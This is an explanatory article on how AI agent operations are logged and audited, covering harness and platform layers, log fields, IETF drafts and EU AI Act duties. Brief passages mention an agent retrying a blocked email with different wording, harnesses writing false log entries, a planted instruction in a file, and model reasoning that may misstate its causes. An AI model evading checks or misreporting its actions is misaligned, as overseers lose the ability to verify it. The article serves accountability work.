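# Operation logs for AI agents and the platforms that run them: what to record and how to check it

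## What is an agent's operation history, and who writes it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file reader or an email sender. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage calendars. Before an agent reports back, it may have opened dozens of files, changed a database and written to people outside the company, but the person who set the task may see only the final message.

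An agent's operation history consists of the records that software kept while the agent worked, and anyone who later wants to know what the agent did has to rely on them. No single program writes the whole history, because an agent's work passes through several layers of software, often run by different companies. Each layer can keep its own log, complete or partial, or keep none. A log is a file or database to which a program adds an entry for each operation.

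### One run through four layers

Suppose an accounting firm has an agent for routine correspondence, and an employee types a message asking it to read the March invoices and email the total to the client. The firm is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes. It is a customer of a platform, which is the company and software that serve the model, including everything they run on a request before and after the model. The harness sits between the operator and the platform. It is the software around the model that passes it messages, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. Some developers call it a "scaffold" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes such terms as blurring faster than people can agree on them.

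The harness assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the employee's request, and sends it to the platform. The model's first reply is a tool call, which is a request that the harness or platform do something outside the model, with stated arguments. Here the argument is the name of the invoice file. The harness opens the file, adds the contents to the list and sends the whole list again. The second reply is another tool call, with the client's address and a short text containing the total. The harness passes these to the email tool, adds the tool's result to the list and sends the list a third time. The third reply tells the employee that the total has been sent. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

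That makes three model calls, two tool calls and one email. Real runs can be far longer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a 2026 paper, describes runs of anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents or parallel branches.

The platform receives all three requests and does more than run the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness sends a structured list, which OpenAI's server turns into the text that the model receives. The server sets the order of the opening parts and supplies the content of one of them, the system message. A platform may also run classifiers, separate models that label a request or a reply, for example as a cyber risk, and can trigger a refusal or another action. If the platform in the example checks every request and every reply,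 it makes six classifier runs in addition to the three model calls. Only the platform can record these runs, and the operator learns of them only if the platform reports them.

Even what the platform does return can be unreadable to the customer. The Codex harness receives a plain-text summary of the model's reasoning and the reasoning itself as an encrypted block, which it stores and sends back with the next request. OpenAI's servers can then decrypt the block. Bolin adds that for customers who have chosen "zero data retention", OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data.

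The harness can record more of the run than any other part of the system, because every message to the model and every tool result passes through it. In Codex, reading a file produces two items. One gives the tool, the exact command and an identifier, and the other gives the same identifier and the file's contents, so a reader can match the result to the request. An operator that runs the harness on its own machines can read all of this except the encrypted parts. The employee may see much less, because the messaging channel's settings determine which parts of the transcript a user sees, as Pirch and colleagues point out. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, and the earlier messages survive only if some program has saved them elsewhere.

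Tools form the next layer. The harness can record the arguments it passed to the email tool and the result that came back, but only the tool can record what it did in between. It might have added a footer, copied the message to an archive address or retried after an error, and then returned only "sent". Whoever runs the tool can read its log, and the operator doesn't run another company's tools. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, but it doesn't sandbox tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking outside tools to models. According to Bolin, those tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

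The last writer is the outside system that delivers the email. Mail servers have kept a public record for decades. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard that governs them, defines a "Received" line that gives the sending machine, the receiving machine, the date and time and, optionally, an identifier. The mailing-list thread *return-path vs delivered-to* quotes a passage of the standard that requires a server to insert this line when it receives a message for delivery. The lines travel with the message, so the client can read them, and nobody at the accounting firm wrote the ones that the client's server added.

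This outside record can differ from the harness's for innocent reasons. Klensin warns that if the sending program stops waiting just before the receiving server confirms that it has the message, the recipient usually gets several copies. The harness's log would then contain one email and the client's inbox two.

One company can run several of these layers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which the company hosts the model, the harness, the sandbox and a "session", which is an append-only log of the run (entries can be added but not changed). The session sits outside the harness so that it survives a crash, but the harness still writes the entries. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the session covers every model call, tool call and result, and a whole run can be reconstructed from it. That description does not include classifier runs.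 An operator who relies on the session is reading a log that the platform's software wrote on the platform's service. Such a log is convenient for finding faults but is weak evidence in a dispute with the platform.

Responsibility for keeping the records is also split. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of agents to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning. It asks organisations that deploy agents to configure the logging for their setting and protect it against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records coherent.

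### Integrity, completeness and accuracy

Three properties decide how far a log can be trusted. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them. It has completeness if every operation of the stated kind has an entry, and accuracy if each entry states what happened. People often treat the first as though it guaranteed the other two. Suppose that the firm's log is meant to cover file reads and emails, and that the run went less well than the employee believes:

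| What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| The agent read the March invoice file. | Entry 1: read the March invoice file. |
| The agent read the payroll file, which nobody had asked for. | No entry. |
| The firm's mail server queued the email, failed to deliver it and gave up after five days. | Entry 2: emailed the total to the client. |

Entry 2 includes a short fingerprint of entry 1, so a later edit to entry 1 would be detectable (engineers call this a hash chain). An independent party also holds a fingerprint of the whole log. Nobody has edited the log, so every fingerprint matches and the log has integrity. But it is incomplete, because the payroll read is missing, and inaccurate, because the client never received the email.

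The missing entry causes no error because the check covers only entries that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states formally that a signature authenticates the entries the audited party supplies, so if that party leaves out an action, the signed entries and their independent fingerprint both still verify. False entries also pass the check, which researchers have confirmed by making a harness write them.

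Entry 2 could have been written without anyone lying. When a server can't transmit an email immediately, it puts the email in a queue and, under Klensin's standard, generally keeps trying for at least four to five days. If an email tool returns "sent" to the harness when the message enters the queue, that result may turn out to be false several days later. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, makes the same distinction between a transcript and an outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Checking a log's accuracy therefore requires evidence from outside the log.

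A log is complete only with respect to a stated kind of operation. For example, it can record every tool call and contain nothing about classifiers. A vendor's claim that its log is complete therefore means little until the vendor names the operations the log is supposed to cover.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Records matter because someone may have to answer for what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case similar to the accounting firm's. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

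Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. Even an excellent auditor may learn little, because an audit cannot recover evidence the system never kept. They also divide auditability into five dimensions, which amount to a specification for the record.

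Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they define accountability as something an auditor establishes from evidence. Lawyers use the word more loosely. A court might order the accounting firm to compensate a client without learning which component chose the wrong attachment. The claim is more persuasive when several companies are involved, because the firm, the platform and the tool's vendor may each blame another and, as Nian and colleagues observe, no single party may hold the complete trace. They also acknowledge that they have not yet audited a deployed system from end to end, so their scheme is a proposal supported by argument and by experiments on its parts.

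The observability tools developers already have, such as dashboards and traces, help them watch and repair a running system but may not be enough for an audit. If a dashboard records prompts and tool names but omits human approvals or the caller's identity, it can be impossible to determine compliance. Nian and colleagues argue that audits will remain important even as models become better behaved, because many failures come from tools, changing outside services and human approvals. The example supports this, since even the most honest model would have reported the email as sent after the tool returned that result.

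### Why agents differ from ordinary software

A conventional program that adds up invoices and emails the total follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. An auditor who has the code and the input can usually work out what the program did, or rerun it to see. Some conventional programs also behave differently from run to run, because they depend on timing or live data, but agents normally do. Many agents take instructions from "skills", which are written descriptions of how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues stress that a skill does not fix a workflow. The model chooses tools as it goes, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

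The effect shows up in test results. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding in all three of three trials. Repeating a run can therefore show what an agent tends to do, but not what it did in a particular earlier run. The operator also cannot always repeat a run safely. Nian and colleagues list deleted files, messages and payments among the outside effects of agents, and a second run of the accounting example on live systems would send the client a second email.

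Because an agent's code is less informative than an ordinary program's and replay is unreliable, auditors rely more on the log, which the software under audit commonly writes. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness writes the record. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct. Ordinary programs also write their own logs, but an auditor can more often check those against the code. An agent may also be able to access its log. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted service, the session, the harness and the sandbox shared one container, so code written by the model ran in the same environment as the record of the model's actions. Anthropic has since separated them.

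However, the harness must call the model and act on its environment, and Dai and colleagues identify these as the two points where an outsider can keep a second record. In the accounting example, the platform receives all three requests. If the harness passed the payroll file to the model, the file's contents are in one of those requests, whatever the harness's own log contains. The client's mail server can show whether an email arrived.

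Anyone auditing such a run has to decide what each layer should have recorded, and in how much detail, and then needs a way to check those records without having watched the run. A harder question is what an operator can do about operations that no one reports, such as the six classifier runs. The firm has no log of those runs, and no outside server has a record of them.

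## What should the record of an agent's operations contain?

An auditor can get from a log only what its fields contain, and whoever designs the log has to choose those fields before anything has gone wrong. The practical method is to list the questions that a client, a manager or an auditor might ask later and to include the field that answers each one. Suppose that the accounting firm's run went as intended and that the harness wrote a full entry for the email. With invented values, it might look like this:

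| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | run 412, call 2 | Which entries in other systems describe this same email? |
| Time | 2 April 2026, requested 10:02:14, result 10:02:15 | Did the approval come before the email? |
| Agent and version | correspondence agent 2.4 | Which agent acted? |
| User | employee 118 | On whose behalf? |
| Model and version | the exact version the platform reported | Could other runs have the same fault? |
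| Tool and version | email tool 3.1 | What was the tool able to do that day? |
| Arguments | to accounts@client.example; "The March total is 12,480 euros"; no attachment | Who received what? |
| Result | "queued", message 88f1 | What did the tool report back? |
| Permission | grant 5531, for email to this address, which employee 118 approved at 10:01:50 | Was the agent allowed to do this? |
| Policy | external email policy, version 3; decision: allow | Which rule applied at the time? |

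A grant is a permission issued by an authorization server, a program separate from the agent. If the platform can answer with a different model from the one requested, the model field needs to contain both the model requested and the model that answered. The operator depends on the platform for the second value.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes two shorter sample entries for an emailed document. Both list the identifier, agent, user, tool, arguments and time, and one also lists a grant. The table adds the model, result and policy.

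### What becomes unanswerable when a field is missing

Without a call's arguments, a log entry shows that the agent sent an email but not to whom. Nian and colleagues describe the same fault in a log that records a database call without the query or the data it returned, and they call such an action covered but not recoverable. A dashboard that counts logged actions would not show that these details are missing.

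The record of an email sent by an agent should include the result, the user and the time. Without the result, nobody can tell whether the tool accepted or rejected the email. Without the user, the firm can't tell whether an employee asked for the email or a scheduled job triggered it. Without the time, the firm can't show that the approval came before the email.

The permission field should distinguish a user's confirmation from a grant issued by an authorization server, which an entry containing only "approved: yes" would not do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a constructed case in which an agent emails an attachment to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the authorization server has no grant that covers the email. The email therefore breaks the firm's policy, which requires a grant. Kasselman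 (2026) likewise says in *AI-Auth*, a draft standard better known as AIMS, that a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not amount to authorization until an authorization server has issued a matching grant.

Without the policy version, an auditor may judge an action by a rule that did not yet exist. For example, if the firm tightened its email policy on 3 April, an auditor who has only the current text may apply it to the email of 2 April. Without the model and tool versions, it is hard to find out how far a fault extends, and impossible to check the common claim that the agent in use is the one the firm documented. So that this claim can be tested, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires each run's record to identify the model, the accompanying tool descriptions and the version of every control, such as an approval step.

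An auditor can use the correlation identifier to fill gaps in other fields, though it contains no information about the email itself. If the harness's entry lacks a recipient, the auditor can use the identifier to find the matching delivery in the mail server's log for that morning, which still lists the recipient. The same constructed case includes an email whose entry has neither a grant nor an identifier. The authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so no surviving record can show whether the email complied.

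Nian and colleagues state the general rule as a proposition. Let π be a policy that a machine can check, and let F be the set of fields needed to decide it. If some field in F is absent from every entry that could bear on π, checking the log returns ⊥ (undecidable) instead of "comply" or "violate". For the policy "email only addresses on the client list", F contains the recipient and the version of the list, so logging more emails without recipients would not help. They concede that this "is not a deep result". It also applies only to a single log, since a second record may supply the missing field. In practice, leaving one field out of a log's design makes a whole class of checks impossible, and usually nobody notices until an audit.

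### Refusals, retries and changes behind the scenes

A log that contains only successful tool calls can be misleading even if every entry is complete. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent retries with different text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get around the rule. The record therefore needs an entry for each refused, failed or repeated call, with the reason and a link to the earlier attempt.

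When the software writes these entries also matters. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, requires the entry for a denied decision to exist before the action would have run, because an entry written afterwards cannot show that a check blocked the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent and expects another once the result is known. If the harness crashes between the two, the auditor finds only the first entry and knows that the outcome is unknown. However, the same software that writes the entry also labels it "written before", and the independent timestamp that could support that label is optional.

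Each approval should have its own entry that identifies exactly what the person approved. The policy in the constructed case requires an approval to include the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, so that nobody can reuse it for a different document. One approval may cover several documents for the same recipient, so people don't have to approve each one separately.

Memory changes are easier to overlook. Many agents keep notes between runs, and a note saved on Monday can shape an email sent on Thursday. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several users through shared storage, where material saved for one user can affect another even without an attacker. To trace such a mix-up, an auditor needs to know what the agent wrote, in which run, and which later runs read it. A harness also changes memory when it replaces a long conversation with a shorter substitute,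 as Codex does. Sharif's format has seven entry types but none specifically for memory, so a memory change made through a tool would appear as an ordinary tool call.

When one agent hands work to another, the record has to preserve the chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues describe agent A giving a task to agent B, which picks a third-party skill that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, B looks responsible, although A started the task and the skill determined which service to call. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give a consumer example in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. A user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell whose agent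 was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party keep its own record. The user's software records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and hand-offs, and the service records what it carried out. Each request carries a shared context, with a trace identifier and references to earlier events, so that an auditor can join the records later. They also want an entry each time authorization changes during a run, such as when an approval arrives or a policy changes.

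The record should also contain the agent's configuration, which applies to every other entry. Sharif recommends opening each session with a fingerprint of the configuration and a list of the tools the agent may use, and gives later configuration changes their own entries. If someone switched off the approval step at noon, for example, an auditor would interpret the emails sent that afternoon differently.

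A log that shows no retries is ambiguous, because the agent may never have retried or the harness may not log retries. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but they consider the measurement problem unsolved.

### The five dimensions of "Auditable Agents"

Nian and colleagues turn these requirements into something an auditor can score by writing the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is the guarantee that protects the evidence. Each element depends on one dimension of auditability.

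Action recoverability concerns what happened and has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of required fields that survive for each. In the previous section's faulty log, the harness logged two of the agent's three operations, so coverage was about 67%. If the email's entry had seven of ten required fields, its fidelity would be 70%. Lifecycle coverage concerns context and is the share of phases, such as retries, approvals and hand-offs, that the record captures. Policy checkability is the share of policies whose compliance an auditor can determine from the record. If one of the firm's four policies needs a missing field, the score is 75%. Responsibility attribution is the share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them. Evidence integrity has a four-step scale, from no protection through append-only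 and hash-chained logs to signed ones.

A system counts as auditable when it reaches a chosen threshold on each dimension. A high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. This is sensible, since a log that doesn't record recipients can't show who they were, even if it is properly signed. Nian and colleagues considered and rejected further dimensions, treating speed of detection as part of policy checkability and privacy as a constraint on how to collect evidence.

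The scheme has practical gaps. It gives no guidance on thresholds, so an operator has to decide whether 90% coverage is good enough. It handles only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval", and not rules about meaning, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer". The coverage score needs a denominator that the log cannot provide, and the 67% above could be calculated only because the example lists what really happened. The integrity scale also does not measure accuracy.

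### What the measurements show

Nian and colleagues support the scheme with measurements from three tools that members of the group helped build. The first, a scanner called Agent Audit, reads source code without running it. It reported 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 of them (44%) critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

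Nian and colleagues treat these security findings as an indirect sign of poor auditability, reasoning that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible where an attacker could use the flaw to alter the log, but a tool that runs any command the model gives it may still log every command accurately. The 617 findings are therefore weak evidence of how many projects omit recipients or approvals, which nobody counted. The sample also contains no commercial products.

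The second tool, Aegis, sits between the model and its tools and checks each call before it runs. For every call it intercepts, it records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. It works with fourteen agent frameworks and adds a few milliseconds to each call. Most of the fields in the example entry are therefore practical to collect. However, Aegis records only part of the chain of responsibility, capturing the immediate caller and the session but not everyone upstream.

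The third experiment tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can then estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its attribution score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the comparison methods. Blind guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, so the lower score is weak evidence of recovery unless the scoring is stricter than a simple share of correct guesses. The other methods' near-zero results suggest that it is.

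An operator also has to set up the method before the logs go missing. It identifies who wrote a passage, but not which files an agent opened or what arguments it passed. Nian and colleagues have not tested it against someone trying to remove the signal, and they present it as a last resort rather than a substitute for logging.

### Should the log contain the arguments?

Several groups are drafting lists of what to record. They broadly agree on the agent's identity, the time and the tool, but disagree about recording the tool's arguments, such as the recipient of the accounting firm's email. The table compares two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) with the Singapore guidance for agent developers.

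| | Sharif | Kasselman | Singapore guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | fingerprint only | not in the minimum list | yes |
| Result | outcome label and fingerprint of the tool's response | authorization decision only | outputs and outcomes |
| Model version | optional | not in the minimum list | not in its logging list |
| Model's reasoning | optional fingerprint | not in the minimum list | yes, including rejected plans |

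Kasselman lists seven minimum items, which centre on permission: the agent, the user or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision on it, the time with a correlation identifier, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. For the firm's email, the action and decision might be recorded only as "send email, allowed". Kasselman also requires enough monitoring to reconstruct the agent's behaviour. The firm could record all seven items and still not meet this requirement, because the record might not show who the email was sent to.

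OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 in December 2025. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, in one entry OWASP asks developers to log the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as a recipient.

Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log to protect privacy. The log instead holds a fingerprint of the arguments, which changes completely if a single character changes. An auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm a value that somebody already has. If the client still has the email and the auditor can rebuild the tool call exactly, down to the order and spelling of every argument, the two fingerprints will match. But an auditor who is trying to find out where an email went can't recover the address from the fingerprint. Sharif does allow an operator to keep the raw data in a separate,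 access-controlled system, linked by the entry's identifier. The log's value then depends on that second system, which the format doesn't require anyone to keep.

The sample entries in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggest a reasonable middle course by recording the recipient in plain text and the attachment as a fingerprint. For most tools, an operator could likewise record in full the short arguments that determine the effect, such as an address, an amount or a file path, and keep bulky content elsewhere under tighter access controls. This would not settle every complaint, because if a client alleges that the text of an email disclosed a secret, someone still has to produce that text.

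The two IETF lists also differ in which people they record. Kasselman's list requires the user the agent acted for, if there was one. Sharif's has fields for a person who overrides the agent or receives a question from it, but none for the person who set the task. An operator that recorded only Sharif's fields could prove which agent sent the email but not whom the agent sent it for.

None of these documents is a finished standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless it is renewed. Sharif's current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. The "Standards Track" label on its cover gives only its intended status, and the IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual submission that is not in any of the organisation's publication streams. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, last revised on 7 September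 2026, is also an individual draft. When its first version appeared in May, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Kuehlewind, 2026) proposed a charter for IETF work on agent auditing, including extensions to existing protocols to carry audit information.

AIMS has progressed furthest. An IETF working group on identity for software has since adopted its July text, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it with the group's own draft. AIMS therefore has more backing than one author's proposal, but it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. The Singapore guidance, a statement of good practice by researchers, companies and officials, is also voluntary.

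### Should it contain the model's reasoning?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Under the Singapore guidance, developers should record this reasoning, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Nian and colleagues define the unit of an audit more narrowly, as the actions that matter to a policy rather than every internal state of the model.

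The case for recording an agent's reasoning is clearest when an action is unexpected. Suppose an action entry shows that the accounting firm's agent opened the payroll file, but not why. If the reasoning mentions a line in the invoice file telling readers to "check payroll first", someone may have planted an instruction, and the firm needs to check the other invoices. If the reasoning shows that the agent confused two file names, clearer names would probably prevent the mistake. Without the recorded reasoning, investigators would have to guess which explanation to pursue.

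But the model wrote the stated reasoning, and nothing in the log ties it to the process that produced the tool call. The model might leave out an influence or give an explanation that played no part. Ordinary traces don't fill this gap because, as Nian and colleagues note, they record what each step did but not what it relied on. The firm could better test the cause by removing the suspicious line from the invoice file and repeating the run. Since agents vary from run to run, it would need to compare many runs with the line against many without it. The comparison would show only whether the line makes the payroll read more likely, not what caused the original one.

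Codex's reasoning arrives encrypted, so an operator can log the summary but cannot inspect the reasoning itself. Sharif's optional fingerprint can confirm that a particular text existed, but an investigator who does not have the text cannot use it. Sharif's format also has optional fields for the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. If the model supplies those numbers, they need the same caution as its prose.

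An operator that can obtain a model's readable reasoning has good reason to keep it, labelled as the model's own account. The reasoning should not replace any field in the example entry. If the model writes that the employee approved the email, the entry should still record the grant.

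## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

No AI law yet requires the accounting firm to keep any field of the example entry. The main logging duties in AI law are in the EU's AI Act, and they will apply only to "high-risk" systems, starting in December 2027. Older rules on drug records, health data, securities and vehicles don't mention agents, but some already apply when an agent does regulated work, and most are more specific than the AI Act about what to record.

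### Providers, deployers and platforms

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns its logging duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its professional work. If the accounting firm bought its correspondence agent from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the firm would be the deployer. If the firm wrote the harness itself and put the agent to work under its own name, it would be both. A platform that only supplies the model is not the provider of the finished agent, though the Act gives it separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act's own use of "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

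Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the Act as it now stands. If the accounting firm started using its correspondence agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It would then have to make sure that the system can log what the Act requires.

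The original software company would then have to help, for example by giving the firm technical documentation and access for testing. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July, releases a supplier from this duty if the supplier clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that ignored such a warning could have a provider's logging duties for software it can't inspect.

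### When does an agent count as high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, if an outside body must assess the product. Many medical devices are in this group. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and grading students. Working for a long time without supervision does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

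Whether a system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, and the provider makes the first assessment. A system built for an Annex III use can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down that assessment before the system goes on sale and must also register the system in an EU database.

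Emailing an invoice total is not on either list, but the accounting firm could still have a high-risk system, because many agents are general-purpose products. Under the European Commission's draft, high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. On this reading, a general office agent whose brochure shows it sorting CVs is high-risk even for a customer who uses it only for invoices. The reading is broad, but providers can avoid this classification by describing their systems' limits clearly and consistently.

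According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole, so splitting a task among several agents does not avoid the rules. If one agent collects applications, another scores them and a third writes the rejections, the question is whether their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. If they do, a log that covers only the scoring agent would leave out part of the regulated system.

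The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is the Act's main rule on logging, and it is short. The European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces it in full. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

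- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it
- letting the deployer monitor the system in use

For most systems, the Act does not specify which fields to record. It does not mention tool calls, arguments, approvals or model versions, and a compliance guide from aai-institute also notes the lack of specific guidance. Providers have to derive the fields from the logging purposes the Act sets out. For an agent that ranks job applicants, the first purpose is a good reason to record the model version, since an unannounced change of model could alter the rankings. The third is a reason to record each ranking and any human correction. But another provider could decide that the same purposes require less, and that reading would not clearly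 violate Article 12.

The EU AI Act sets a minimum list of log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which compare people's faces or other physical traits with a database, usually without their taking part. The logs must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must carry out this verification separately before the deployer acts on an identification. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work where it considers the check disproportionate.

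If the police arrest someone after such a match, a log with the minimum contents would show which picture produced the match, which database the system searched, and who confirmed the result. It would not have to show how confident the system was or which pictures produced no match. The list of minimum contents, the most detailed in the Act, also leaves out the software and model versions, though the general purposes may still require them.

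It is less clear whether Article 12 covers operations on the platform. One argument that it does is that a classifier that declines a request and sends it to another model can change the system's output, and monitoring is meant to catch such events. Another is that the Act regulates the system as a whole, including a model that runs on someone else's servers. The argument against is that the provider designs the logging and can't include classifier runs that the platform doesn't report. The text doesn't settle either point, and the Commission hasn't yet published the guidelines it is required to issue on applying Article 12.

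### Who keeps the logs, and who can ask for them

Article 12 requires only that a system be able to write logs, and other articles require the provider and deployer to keep them. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty and minimum period for the deployer. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The provider's instructions must also explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

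Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This limit is reasonable, since nobody can store a file they never had, but its effect depends on how many companies share the work. For example, a software company might sell an employer a hiring agent that runs on a platform's model. An applicant's CV describes her research on computer viruses, and the platform's classifier wrongly labels the request a cyber risk. A different model then answers and ranks her lower than the usual one would have.

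| Record | Who holds it | Does Article 19 or 26(6) require that party to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking and who read it | Employer | Yes, as deployer |
| The requests and replies | Software company, if it hosts the harness | Yes, as provider |
| The classifier's label and the change of model | Platform | No, if it supplies only the model |

If the platform reports nothing, neither the software company nor the employer breaks the rule by having no record of the switch. Neither article requires anyone to keep that record, even though the applicant's case may depend on it. The Act also doesn't define "control". A company that can download its logs from a platform's dashboard for thirty days arguably controls them during that time and should save a copy, but one could also argue that whoever runs the server controls them.

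The Act offers a partial remedy through the contract between the companies. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model, tools or services to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Parliament and Council have now made breaches of this duty subject to a fine, which for most companies can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A software company could use the clause to insist on a report of every classifier action and model switch. However, the article does not mention logs, and a platform may argue that its customer can comply without them. A small customer would have little bargaining power to challenge this.

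If a competent authority makes a request and states its reasons, Article 21 requires the provider to hand over the information needed to show that the system conforms to the Act. The provider must also give access to the automatically generated logs under its control. The deployer has a looser duty to cooperate. If the provider is outside the EU, its representative inside the EU must be able to supply the logs. An equality body looking into the hiring agent would normally go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products, which can ask the provider or the deployer on its behalf. Article 21 gives no right of access to the applicant, or to a deployer who wants to see the provider's logs.

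The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives only regulators a way to get information that a platform withholds. If a market surveillance authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it may ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to enforce access. This helps only if the platform still has the record when the request arrives, and Article 19 doesn't require a company that only supplies the model to keep it.

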